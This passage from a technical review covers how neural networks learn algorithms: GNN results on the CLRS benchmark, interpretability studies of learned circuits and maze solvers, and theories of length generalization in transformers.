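| Graphs (12) | 86.4% | 74.1% | 98.6% |
| Strings (2) | 49.1% | 49.1% | 99.7% |
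| Geometry (3) | 94.1% | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| All 30 | 80.0% | 75.8% | 96.6% |

Triplet-GMPNN is a GNN with additional messages for groups of three nodes. RANR replaces the aggregation with a recurrent network that reads the neighbours' messages one after another. The two systems' overall averages differ by only four points, but their strengths are nearly opposite. Reading messages in order seems to help on lists, which are ordered, and to hurt on graphs, whose nodes have no order. This pattern fits the idea of alignment well.

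FloydNet stores a vector for each ordered pair of nodes rather than for each node. To update the vector for (i, k), it combines the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for each intermediate node j, then takes a weighted average of the results. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm similarly combines distances through an intermediate node. On the Floyd–Warshall task, FloydNet scored 96.2% and Triplet-GMPNN scored 48.5%.

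This is good evidence that matching the algorithm's data flow helps, but not that the learned modules must have only linear steps left to learn. Floyd–Warshall takes a minimum where FloydNet takes a weighted average, so FloydNet's learned modules still have to produce the nonlinear step.

Mohsenvand's network also works on pairs of items. Half of its channels count how many third items pass two learned tests, and output only whether one count is at least as large as another. The other half keep the strength of the best third item as a real number. Trained without hints, the network averaged 97.04% with a separate network for each task and 97.20% with one network for all 30 tasks. The separate networks had fewer than 0.2 million parameters each, while FloydNet had at least 73 million when trained without hints. Choosing a version of the network for each task gave a higher average of 97.98%,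 but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. With the choices registered in advance, the average was 94.77%.

### Which algorithms still cause errors

Although theorists associate GNNs most closely with dynamic programming, FloydNet scores lower on that family of algorithms than on any other except divide and conquer. The divide-and-conquer family has only one task, finding the part of a list with the largest sum, and Yu and colleagues treat the algorithm for that task as dynamic programming too.

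Alignment explains part of this result. One of the three tasks is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. The count for each matrix multiplication is a product of three numbers, so the step is not linear. But another task, building the best search tree for a list of keys, needs only sums and a minimum. The best tree for a range of keys consists of a root and the best trees for the keys on either side. FloydNet scored 74.5% on this task without hints and 82.9% with them.

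Mohsenvand attributes the difficulty to training. A search through every program in a small language found the correct rule from 200 training inputs, and that rule was right on the whole official test. Gradient descent, trained on the final answers, did not find it. Mohsenvand wrote the language with the answer in mind, so the search doesn't show that a machine could find the rule unaided. But it suggests that training can fail to find the right structure even when that structure is available. Comparing an architecture with an algorithm cannot rule out this kind of failure.

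The errors on strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another, came from the training graphs. In most of the errors in Mohsenvand's experiments, the network chose the right group but the wrong entry point, a node where edges from other groups arrive. Small training graphs rarely contain groups with several entry points. Adding graphs with such groups to the training set raised the score from 90.0% to 98.2% with no other change to the network.

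Mohsenvand also automated the search for cases missing from the training set. The method made random edits to small graphs, one edge at a time, and added the graphs on which several trained networks gave different answers. This raised the score to 97.1%. At 128 nodes, however, the network trained on these graphs scored 80.0%, compared with 87.4% for the one trained on hand-designed graphs. As with the U-shaped curve for shortest paths, a network whose architecture suits the task can still learn the wrong rule from unsuitable graphs.

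Depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before turning back. Each step depends on the steps before it, so the algorithm fits poorly with networks that update all nodes or pairs at once. At 64 nodes, FloydNet scored 75.1% without hints and 100% with hints, but at 160 nodes it scored only 60.6% without hints and 26.4% with hints. Mohsenvand's main network scored 73.0%. A stricter version carried only yes-or-no results from round to round and ran for as many rounds as there were nodes. It was right on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

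The extra rounds have a theoretical explanation. Mohsenvand proves that if the complexity classes NC and P differ, as is widely conjectured, the number of rounds for depth-first search must grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the graph's size. Alignment predicted this failure in the sense that a short parallel computation has the wrong structure for a long sequential one.

The stricter version also has weaknesses that follow directly from its design. String matching requires carrying a count along a text, which the stricter version cannot do, and it failed at that task until Mohsenvand supplied the count as a fixed program. Deciding whether two line segments cross requires multiplying coordinates, but the stricter version can only compare them. The main network, which can use real numbers, scored 99.3% on this task. That score doesn't contradict the rule that ReLU networks extrapolate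 curved functions badly, because two segments always have four endpoints, so the input stays the same size even when the other tasks are tested on larger inputs.

Input representation matters on CLRS, as it did in the gravity experiment. In the task-scheduling problem, deadlines can be later when there are more tasks, so they go beyond the training range on larger inputs. Mohsenvand divided each deadline by the number of tasks, which keeps the values on the scale seen in training, and the score on this problem rose from 91.9% to 99.1%.

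Alignment did not predict FloydNet's success on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through all the towns. No fast exact algorithm is known that a network could copy. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on problems with up to 100 towns and random distances between them, then tested it on problems with 101 to 200 towns. With ten attempts per problem, it found an optimal tour 99.8% of the time. When most problems with several optimal tours were excluded, it still found the best tour 92.6% of the time. A network can therefore extrapolate to larger problems even when nobody can name the algorithm it is aligned with.

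### What a benchmark average can show

Researchers sometimes treat a high CLRS score as a measurement of alignment. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which uses language models to design networks, presents success on the benchmark as evidence of improved algorithmic alignment. The scores alone can't support this conclusion, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Heapsort, quicksort, bubble sort and insertion sort all return the same sorted list, so training a network only on final answers doesn't specify which of the four it should learn. FloydNet's 100% score on all four therefore doesn't show that it learned any of them.

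Comparisons between systems are also hard to interpret because scores depend on training data as well as architecture. With the same architecture and settings, FloydNet averaged 90.1% when trained on the benchmark's fixed set of examples and 96.6% when trained on an unlimited supply of new ones. On one string-matching algorithm, the extra data raised the score from 27% to 99%. More data could therefore account for much of the progress since 2022, at least on some tasks.

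The effect of hints is hard to isolate for a similar reason. FloydNet scored 94% on binary search without hints and 25% with them, but the networks also differed in depth. Hints take up memory, so Yu and colleagues gave the networks with hints only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for the others. Ten of the 30 scores in the published average come from networks trained with hints. Without hints, the average is 94.8%.

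Small differences between averages mean even less. Mohsenvand's separate networks beat FloydNet's published average by 0.4 points, but they scored higher on 10 tasks, tied on 7 and scored lower on 13, so ranking by the number of tasks won would put FloydNet first.

Scoring each node separately can also hide failures. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that existing methods get most individual nodes right on Bellman–Ford and on Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees, but seldom solve a whole graph. Triplet-GMPNN scored 97.4% on Bellman–Ford, but if errors at the 64 nodes were independent, only about 18% of graphs would be entirely correct. On Prim's algorithm, where it scored 87.6%, about one graph in 5,000 would be. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figures are probably higher. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with travelling salesman tours, where a score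 based on individual edges stayed above 90% while the share of optimal tours ranged from 0% to 96%.

A larger graph also doesn't necessarily have longer shortest paths. The graphs in the official Bellman–Ford test have 64 nodes, but their longest correct paths have only 4 to 7 edges. Mohsenvand's main network was at least 99% accurate on that test. Mohsenvand also tested it on a map of 250 towns, the furthest of which was 63 roads from the source. After 71 rounds, the networks from three training runs correctly identified the previous town on the shortest path for only 58, 27 and 137 of the towns. All the errors were for towns at least 27 roads from the source, while the paths in training had at most 15 edges.

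The stricter version was right for every town on the same map. However, it adds path lengths and takes their minimum by a fixed rule, so the designer had supplied most of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Mohsenvand therefore reports such results separately from the learned ones.

### Newer benchmarks and calls for stricter standards

Later benchmarks address some of these gaps. SALSA-CLRS (2023) adds distributed and randomized algorithms and much larger graphs. CLRS-Text (2024) turns the original tasks into text for language models, and DSR-Bench (2025) tests language models on data structure operations. GraphBench (2025) includes seven algorithmic tasks on graphs, with several levels of difficulty and separate tests on larger graphs.

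Yu and colleagues tested FloydNet and three older GNNs at one of the larger sizes from SALSA-CLRS, 160 nodes, after training on 16. Without hints, the scores were:

| Network | Breadth-first search | Dijkstra's shortest paths | Minimum spanning tree | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN(E) | 99.3% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 19.7% |
| PGN | 99.5% | 97.2% | 84.6% | 29.9% |
| RecGNN | 99.5% | 76.0% | 66.6% | 18.7% |
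| FloydNet | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 60.6% |

The four networks now perform about equally well on breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a source one edge at a time, as messages do in a GNN. All four still fail at depth-first search.

In the position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, He, Nerem and colleagues (March 2026) argue that the field as a whole needs better standards. They object that most evaluations measure only the accuracy of final outputs and test generalization mainly by making graphs larger. They also find that evaluations often omit running time, robustness and the quality of partial results. Coauthors Nerem, Jegelka and Wittig helped to develop the theory.

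They propose that benchmarks vary several kinds of difficulty separately. One is the density and shape of the graph, which produced the U-shaped curve in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Another is the number of reasoning steps; varying it would have exposed the failure on the 250-town map. A third is how the input is encoded, such as training on whole numbers and testing on decimals. They also want researchers to report how often a network breaks a hard constraint, for example by returning a route that doesn't exist.

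He and colleagues add the more basic requirement that researchers explain why anyone should use a neural network instead of the algorithm. For sorting a list or finding a shortest path on a known map, the ordinary program is faster and always correct. They see a better case for neural networks where the input is noisy or the network has to learn part of it. For example, a system may have to estimate the cost of crossing each square of a map from an image before it can plan a route. For that task, they recommend comparing the network with a system that predicts the costs and passes them to an exact shortest-path program.

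Measuring each kind of difficulty separately would help locate failures but might not explain them. If one system handles deep graphs and another does not, the two may also differ in training data, number of layers and use of hints. Attributing the difference in performance to alignment would require comparing two networks that are identical except for the operation in question, as Xu and colleagues did.

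## What trained networks compute when their weights are examined

Researchers cannot tell from benchmark scores whether a network has learned the algorithm its architecture matches, so they have to examine its internal computation. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) call a learned algorithm effective if its outputs are correct, and faithful if its internal steps match those of the target algorithm.

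A network can be effective or faithful without being both. If the four-round GNN in the monster game searched from both ends, it was effective but not faithful to Bellman–Ford. A network that carries out every Bellman–Ford step but makes each result 1% too large is close to faithful, yet its answers are far off on long routes.

### Writing an algorithm directly into the weights

Judging faithfulness requires a reference to compare with. Saldyt and Kambhampati obtain one by neural compilation, which calculates, without training, weights that make a network run a given program. They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford into graph attention networks, a type of GNN that aggregates by taking a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors. The network computes the averaging weights, called attention, from the two nodes and the edge between them.

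The compiled Bellman–Ford network stores four numbers at each node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the identifier of the previous node on its path, and its own identifier. In the four-node example, with identifiers 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for s, a, b and c, node a would hold (3, 1, 0.5, 0.25) after two steps, because its shortest path arrives from b. Each round works as follows:

1. Every neighbour receives a score, which is a large negative number times the cost of arriving through it.
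2. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With costs of 4 and 3 and a multiplier of −10, the cheaper route gets 99.995% of the weight, so the average is almost a minimum.
3. Neighbours that the search has not reached get no weight. A node with no other candidate selects itself and keeps its values.
4. The node takes over the chosen neighbour's identifier and adds the edge weight to that neighbour's distance.

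The smallest version has about 500 parameters. It proves that suitable weights exist, though Saldyt and Kambhampati made two changes to the architecture so that those weights would be easier to write down. In the standard version, edge weights influence only the attention and not the content that a node receives, so the network has no natural place to add up distances. The first change passes edge weights on with the content. This raised the average accuracy of trained Bellman–Ford networks from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run hardly improved. The second change adds a table with one entry for each pair of nodes, which limits the network to graphs of one size.

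### Trained networks on three algorithms

Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained ordinary graph attention networks on CLRS, with at least 128 runs for the main comparison. The training graphs had up to 16 nodes. Accuracy was about 99% at the trained sizes for all three algorithms, but differed greatly on larger graphs:

| Average accuracy on larger graphs | Breadth-first search | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first search |
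|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Best single run | 99.7% | 92.2% | 21.0% |
| Hints that visit one neighbour at a time | 92.9% | – | – |
| Fewer kinds of hint | – | – | 11.7% |
| No hints | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

The middle rows are controls. Depth-first search has longer hint sequences than breadth-first search, so Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the hints for breadth-first search by expanding one neighbour at a time. Its accuracy barely fell. The hints for depth-first search also contain more kinds of information, including visiting times and a stack of unfinished nodes. Reducing them to the two kinds that breadth-first search uses made no difference.

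Removing the hints improved all three averages. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, part of the gain may be because some of the runs with hints used extra regularization, which lowered their average. But the hints clearly were not necessary, which casts doubt on the idea that networks learn an algorithm by being shown its intermediate states.

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by checking how well each trained network predicted the hints over the course of a run, and how closely its attention matched the target algorithm's choice of neighbours. The hint predictions were good only in the early steps. The attention barely resembled the algorithm's choices even at first, and the match then got worse. Both held even for breadth-first search, where the final answers were nearly all correct. Across runs, neither measure was strongly related to accuracy.

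These measures can give low scores to a network that follows the algorithm. A network might track distances correctly but predict the hints wrongly because its output layer decodes the distances badly. The attention comparison assumes one particular way of carrying out the algorithm. Since the standard architecture has no natural way to accumulate edge weights between rounds, a trained Bellman–Ford network may have had to do some of the accumulation in its output layers. Low scores show that the networks departed from this version of the algorithm, but they don't identify the procedure the networks followed.

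### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in NC, but depth-first search that visits neighbours in a fixed order is thought not to be.

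Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, had made a related argument about idle nodes. A GNN updates every node in every round, while a sequential algorithm typically changes one item per step. On a 64-node graph, the other 63 nodes must preserve their contents exactly and ignore all incoming messages, and the network has to learn to do this too. They compared sequential and parallel algorithms for the same three tasks, training on up to 16 items and testing on 64. A standard GNN scored:

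| Task | Sequential algorithm | Parallel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | Binary search: 79.8% | Compare all items at once: 100% |
| Sorting | Bubble sort: 34.5% | Swap neighbouring pairs in parallel: 52.4% |
| Strongly connected components | Two depth-first searches: 34.0% | Forward and backward breadth-first searches: 75.0% |

This study usefully complements the later one because it keeps the task the same and changes only the algorithm in the hints. The sorting result is weak, since the parallel score varied by 23 points between three runs. Engelmayer and colleagues also concede that the share of busy nodes is only loosely related to accuracy. Their two algorithms for connected components have equally poor worst-case figures, but one scored more than twice as high.

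NC membership is less clearly the right dividing line. Binary search is a shallow computation, needing only about six steps for 64 items, but the parallel method still did better. When a GNN runs breadth-first search or Bellman–Ford, it needs one round per edge of the path. A chain of 1,000 nodes therefore takes 999 rounds, far more than NC allows, although other parallel methods solve the same problems faster. Shortest paths in the official CLRS graphs have only a few edges, so the networks may have done well because each answer depended on few earlier steps. The control for hint length does not rule this out, because it lengthened the hints but not the chain of steps behind each answer.

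The reduced hints for depth-first search have a similar limitation. The network no longer had to predict the stack, but a faithful version would still have to track it.

The hypothesis is also consistent with networks learning depth-first search, which FloydNet with hints and Mohsenvand's stricter network both mastered at 64 nodes. The architecture and the number of rounds evidently matter a great deal.

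Saldyt and Kambhampati discuss two rival explanations for why training may not find the textbook procedure. The first is a "scalar bottleneck". A compiled program keeps each variable in a single number, but trained networks tend to spread information over many units, so gradient descent may rarely reach the compiled kind of solution. The second is that many different procedures fit the training data, and the textbook one is a tiny fraction of them.

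Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 networks of the minimal size on Bellman–Ford, using the adjusted architecture. Average accuracy was 74% and the best was 89%, although the compiled weights solve the task perfectly. Training a compiled network further often damaged it. Average accuracy fell to just above 80%, and results varied widely with the order of the training examples. Correct weights therefore exist for Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, but gradient descent did not find them or reliably keep them. Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that the scalar bottleneck does not fully explain why breadth-first search is easier to learn than depth-first search.

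### Circuits in graph neural networks

Comparing a trained network with a compiled one requires a guess about which algorithm to compile. *MINAR* starts from the trained network instead and looks for its circuit, a small set of connections between individual units that accounts for its behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy. For shortest paths, the copy has all edge weights set to zero and the starting values swapped, so that the source holds 1,000 and the other nodes hold 0.
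2. For each connection, multiply the change in the sending unit's output by the gradient of the loss at the receiving unit. This estimates the effect of corrupting that one connection, without a separate run for each.
3. Average the scores over all nodes and graphs, because a GNN uses the same units at every node.
4. Add the highest-scoring connections to the circuit one at a time, each with a complete path from input to output.

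The circuit then has to pass two tests. The network should still work with only the circuit, and should fail without it.

The first case study used the two-step Bellman–Ford network trained with an L1 penalty. Its circuit had 10 of the 18,240 connections, matching the number of nonzero parameters in Nerem and colleagues' theorem for this design. The circuit alone had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,900. This was an easy test of the method because the penalty had already made the circuit's weights the largest, so choosing the largest weights found the same circuit.

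The network was accurate on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit had not yet reached its final form. The circuit still had 73 connections at that point, then 31 after 2,000 passes and 10 after 3,000, while test accuracy hardly changed. Networks with other random starting weights ended with circuits that did the same job with different units. Comparing a trained network's weights with compiled ones unit by unit could therefore miss a faithful copy of the algorithm.

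A variant of this experiment bears on the linear alignment hypothesis. The researchers removed each node's edge to itself, so that the built-in minimum no longer included the node's own distance. The module after the aggregation then had to compare the two values, and its weights showed that it had learned approximately

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

where a is the best offer from a neighbour and b is the node's own value. This is a nonlinear step, but a ReLU unit can carry it out exactly at any scale. The hypothesis, which asks for linear steps, is therefore stricter than it needs to be in this case. The learned version was slightly off. Its two weights were 0.5905 and 0.6102 where they should have been equal, so the correction began only when the neighbour's offer was about 3% worse than the node's own value.

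### Shared circuits and a hidden shortcut

In a further experiment, the network had to report both the shortest distance and whether a node was reachable at all, which is a job for breadth-first search. It got its own starting values for the second task, and it classified every node correctly on a test set with graphs of up to 200 nodes. But the circuit for both tasks had only 11 connections and was almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The score for "reachable" was

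2.65 − 0.29 × (internal value for the distance)

The network labelled a node as reachable if its distance was small enough. Unreachable nodes keep a value near 1,000, so the rule works as long as real distances stay low. The formula crosses zero at an internal value of about 9, so the network would label a node at the end of a long enough edge as unreachable. Larger graphs with edges of ordinary length do not expose this error.

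The second case study trained one GNN on seven graph tasks at once. On graphs of 80 nodes, it scored 98% on breadth-first search, about 82% on both Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford, 48% on minimum spanning trees and 36% on depth-first search. It also scored 97% at finding articulation points (nodes whose removal disconnects the graph) and 88% at finding bridges (edges whose removal disconnects it).

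The networks had groups of circuits with many connections in common. One group was for Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford and Prim's algorithm for spanning trees, and another was for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. *MINAR* suggests that this overlap could explain why training on related tasks together improves performance. Some of the overlap may only reflect shared inputs, because the first three algorithms all use edge weights.

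The second group is puzzling because the textbook methods for finding articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search, yet the network did well on both tasks and badly on depth-first search itself. It may use other information about a node's surroundings. Articulation points are also probably rare in these random graphs, so answering "no" would usually be right. Overlapping circuits show that two tasks share some machinery, but not that this machinery performs the textbook algorithm.

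### Networks that solve larger mazes

Mazes allow a more detailed test because they can be made harder in many ways. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined two existing networks that take an image of a maze and mark the path from start to target. Both apply one trained step repeatedly and can run longer on larger mazes. DT-Net repeats the step a chosen number of times. PI-Net uses a numerical solver to look for a fixed point, a state that the step leaves unchanged. Earlier researchers had suggested that such networks extrapolate because they learn an iterative algorithm that converges to the solution.

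Both networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, so judged by maze size alone, it had learned to solve mazes. PI-Net was almost perfect up to 59 × 59, but its accuracy declined on larger mazes.

However, the training mazes all started at a dead end and contained no loops. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell to 72% for DT-Net and 94% for PI-Net. Both networks failed more often as loops were added, and extra iterations did not help.

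DT-Net's behaviour on mazes with loops resembles dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the target. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path. Squares on a loop always have at least two open neighbours, so the method never blocks them, and DT-Net left the same loops in its answers. Over 143,000 mazes with dead-end starts, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the wrong answers. PI-Net's answers looked similar but often had pieces missing.

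*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about 2023 work at the research organization FAR AI, reaches the same conclusion by examining the network's intermediate outputs. Its author trained a network of DT-Net's design and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze, where the dead ends gradually filled in from their tips. The plots are direct evidence of the process, but they cover only one maze. The post also notes that the training mazes had no loops, so each had only one path between any two points and the network never had to find the shortest.

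Knutson and colleagues conclude, however, that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately. Dead-end filling works when the start has several open neighbours, but DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of small mazes with such a start. The failure rate stayed about the same as mazes grew, and in the failures the paper illustrates, the mistakes are often at the start or right beside it. That would fit a local fault, in which the network's output at the start was undetermined because it never saw a start with several openings in training.

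Convergence was a poor predictor of success. PI-Net settled at a fixed point on every maze analysed but did not solve all the large ones. DT-Net solved them all, although its internal state usually ended up alternating between two points. This happened in 79 of 100 mazes at the smallest size and at least 88 of 100 at the larger sizes reported. The output was still correct because the last layers turned both states into the same image. A common stopping rule, which ends the run when the state stops changing, would never take effect while the state alternates.

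Adding loops to the training mazes sharply improved DT-Net's overall accuracy but made it worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Accuracy rose even when each wall of a 9 × 9 maze had only a 1% chance of opening, which puts a loop in about 15% of the mazes. The network trained only on mazes without loops was the best at large mazes and the easiest to explain, whereas Knutson and colleagues could not match the retrained networks' answers to any known algorithm.

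### Wrong procedures and numerical errors

Success on larger inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a particular algorithm when only size changes. Dead-end filling and shortest-path search give the same answer on every maze without loops, and the reachability shortcut gives the same answer as breadth-first search when distances are short.

Failure on larger inputs is also ambiguous, because it can come from the solver's settings rather than the trained weights. PI-Net's solver has a setting that limits how much information it keeps from earlier iterations. The network failed on every 49 × 49 maze when this limit was 40, which appears to have been the original value. Raising the limit to 1,000 gave high accuracy at that size with the same trained weights. Anyone who had tested only the limit of 40 could easily have concluded that PI-Net had not learned a general method.

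Small errors in the weights can have the same effect. The ten-connection circuit has the structure of Bellman–Ford, but its test loss is not zero, and its errors could compound over repeated passes. Saldyt and Kambhampati treat any accuracy below 100% as a sign that the network has missed part of the algorithm. By that standard, such a circuit would be unfaithful even though it has the right steps in the right order.

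The pattern of errors can help distinguish numerical error from a wrong procedure. Numerical error tends to grow with the number of steps, and a more exact operation may remove it, as when Mohsenvand replaced a smoothed count without retraining. A wrong procedure fails on particular structures even when the input is small, as DT-Net did on 9 × 9 mazes with loops, and its wrong answers may match those of another known algorithm. The depth-first search networks fell from about 99% at the trained sizes to 12% on larger graphs. The cause of that drop remains unknown because Saldyt and Kambhampati report neither a compiled version nor another algorithm that makes the same mistakes.

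## Whether the theory carries over to transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are closely related to GNNs. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and keeps a vector for each one. In every layer, attention, the weighted averaging that graph attention networks use, adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a small MLP then processes the result. In language models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the aggregation runs on a graph in which every token has an edge from each earlier one. The network generates its answer one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next.

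A transformer would be aligned with an algorithm if attention gathered the information the algorithm needs and left the MLPs only easy functions to learn. The counterpart of size generalization is length generalization, which means accuracy on sequences longer than any in training. Because the vocabulary is fixed, individual tokens stay within the training range, but positions can fall outside it. Many transformers add a learned vector for each position, and training on sequences of up to 50 tokens leaves the vector for position 80 at its random starting value.

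A longer input also dilutes attention. If the relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other score, the softmax gives it 89% of the weight among 20 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer problem gets no extra rounds of computation within a single prediction.

### A programming language for transformers

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose the closest counterpart to algorithmic alignment, a conjecture that uses the programming language RASP-L. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can apply a function to every token separately, or it can, for each token, select earlier tokens by some rule and take their mean, maximum or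 minimum.

The language has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Ordinary values are 8-bit integers, so a function of one value has only 256 cases, which an MLP can memorize. Operations on positions are more restricted, so a program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot add or halve them.

According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

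1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. It can do so in a simple way, meaning that a short RASP-L program solves the task.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Copying a sequence meets these conditions if all its tokens are different. Suppose the input is "a c d b" and the network has output "a c" so far. It can find the earlier c and copy the token that follows it, d. This rule, known as an induction head, works at any length and needs no information about positions. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 tokens perfectly.

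The rule breaks down if the input contains only two kinds of token, as in "a b a a b", because an a then matches several earlier a's that are followed by different tokens. The network must instead track its position in the copy and look up the matching position in the input, which requires position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Transformers failed to copy sequences of this kind that were longer than those in training, although the instruction is the same as for inputs without repeated tokens.

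### Turning failure into success

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Recurrent networks can learn to solve it on long strings. The natural method flips the answer at each 1, which requires a loop. Counting all the 1s first would avoid the loop, but the counts would get larger as the strings got longer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

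In a revised format, a letter labels each bit, and the network writes its running answer, with + for an even number of 1s and − for an odd number. For the input "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", it writes "+ c − d +". Each prediction requires only finding the next 1 or flipping the last sign, and writing the output one symbol at a time provides the loop. Every model trained on strings of up to 40 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly.

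Writing out intermediate results in a scratchpad does not help in itself. When the network wrote the last digit of the number of ones before giving the parity, it showed no significant length generalization. On the task of finding the most frequent token, models did better without a scratchpad than with one. The conjecture predicts both results, because neither scratchpad reduces the task to short RASP-L steps.

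Addition shows the effect of diversity. When the digits were labeled, transformers could add longer numbers than those in training if the digits were random. Zhou and colleagues then tested sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Networks that wrote the answer from right to left still succeeded, but those that wrote it from left to right failed. Working from the right, the digit just written shows whether to carry, whereas the first digit on the left depends on every later pair of digits.

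Random sums rarely reveal this weakness because they seldom contain long chains of carries. A pair of digits passes a carry along only if it adds up to 9, which happens one time in ten. When the training data included long chains much more often, the left-to-right networks also generalized. As with shortest paths, ordinary random examples don't rule out shortcuts, so the training data has to include examples that do.

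In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1, using training data in which the last five bits were always 1. The transformer still answered correctly when one of those five was 0. Looking for a zero anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, whereas ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer. The transformer's result contrasts with the results on missing directions in MLPs, and they note that it does not hold for MLPs.

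The conjecture is about how a transformer behaves, not the weights it learns. Zhou and colleagues did test a counting network on random sequences, and it nearly always added 1 to the previous number, as the intended program would. But it sometimes stopped too early, which suggests that it had learned only part of the program.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the link between short programs and easy learning. It suggests that large transformers with random starting weights probably mix many computations chaotically, so a short program could exist without training finding it easily. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because failing to write a short program does not prove that none exists.

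### From a conjecture to a theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the conjecture with a theorem about an idealized learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept up to n tokens. Among those that match the target exactly on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens, it chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends on position alone.

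This last penalty determines how strongly tokens more than n/2 apart attend to each other, which the training data cannot do because the training inputs have at most n/2 tokens. The penalty for nonzero parameters in Nerem and colleagues' theorem plays a similar role, since it excludes units that switch on only outside the training range. Ordinary training has no such position penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialization has a similar effect in wide networks.

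The theorem also needs a description of one algorithm that works at every length. Huang and colleagues define a "limit transformer", which accepts inputs of any length but can use positions in only two ways. It can use a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, and it can use the distance between two tokens up to a fixed limit. Theorem 7 then states that two conditions are equivalent:

- A limit transformer of this kind computes the target.
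- The learner's complexity scores stay bounded, and there is a length N₀ such that for all n > N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens.

The proof relies on there being only finitely many algorithms below any given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long. After finitely many rejections, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not specify N₀.

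To identify tasks that satisfy the first condition, Huang and colleagues extend C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program counts earlier tokens that meet some condition, adds or subtracts the counts, and compares them. It can check whether a string has more a's than b's, or whether brackets balance. Every program in the extended language corresponds to a limit transformer, so the theorem covers every task that such a program can solve.

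Other tasks provably have no limit transformer. Suppose one person sees the first N tokens and another sees the next N. If a limit transformer can do the task, the first person can send the second a message of C log N bits, where C is a constant, that is enough to finish the computation. But if the second half must reproduce an arbitrary first half of N binary symbols, the message needs N bits, which is more than C log N for large enough N, whatever C is. When N is 1,000, for example, log₂ N is only about 10. So no limit transformer can copy arbitrary strings, and Huang and colleagues also rule out addition.

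For some other tasks, the only proven result is that no program in the extended C-RASP language solves them. Parity is one such task. Another, which looks even simpler, is to decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. A recurrent network only has to store the most recent a or b. A program that looks back a fixed distance misses that letter after a long enough run of e's, and counting the a's and b's does not determine which came last.

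Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognize. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on those 13 languages and failed where no program exists.

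These results are strong evidence that C-RASP separates easy tasks from hard ones, although Huang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the predictions were not fully blind. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on one task at a time, and writing out intermediate steps turned failure into success on parity. Their failures therefore do not set a limit for large language models that can write out such steps.

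### How long the training examples must be

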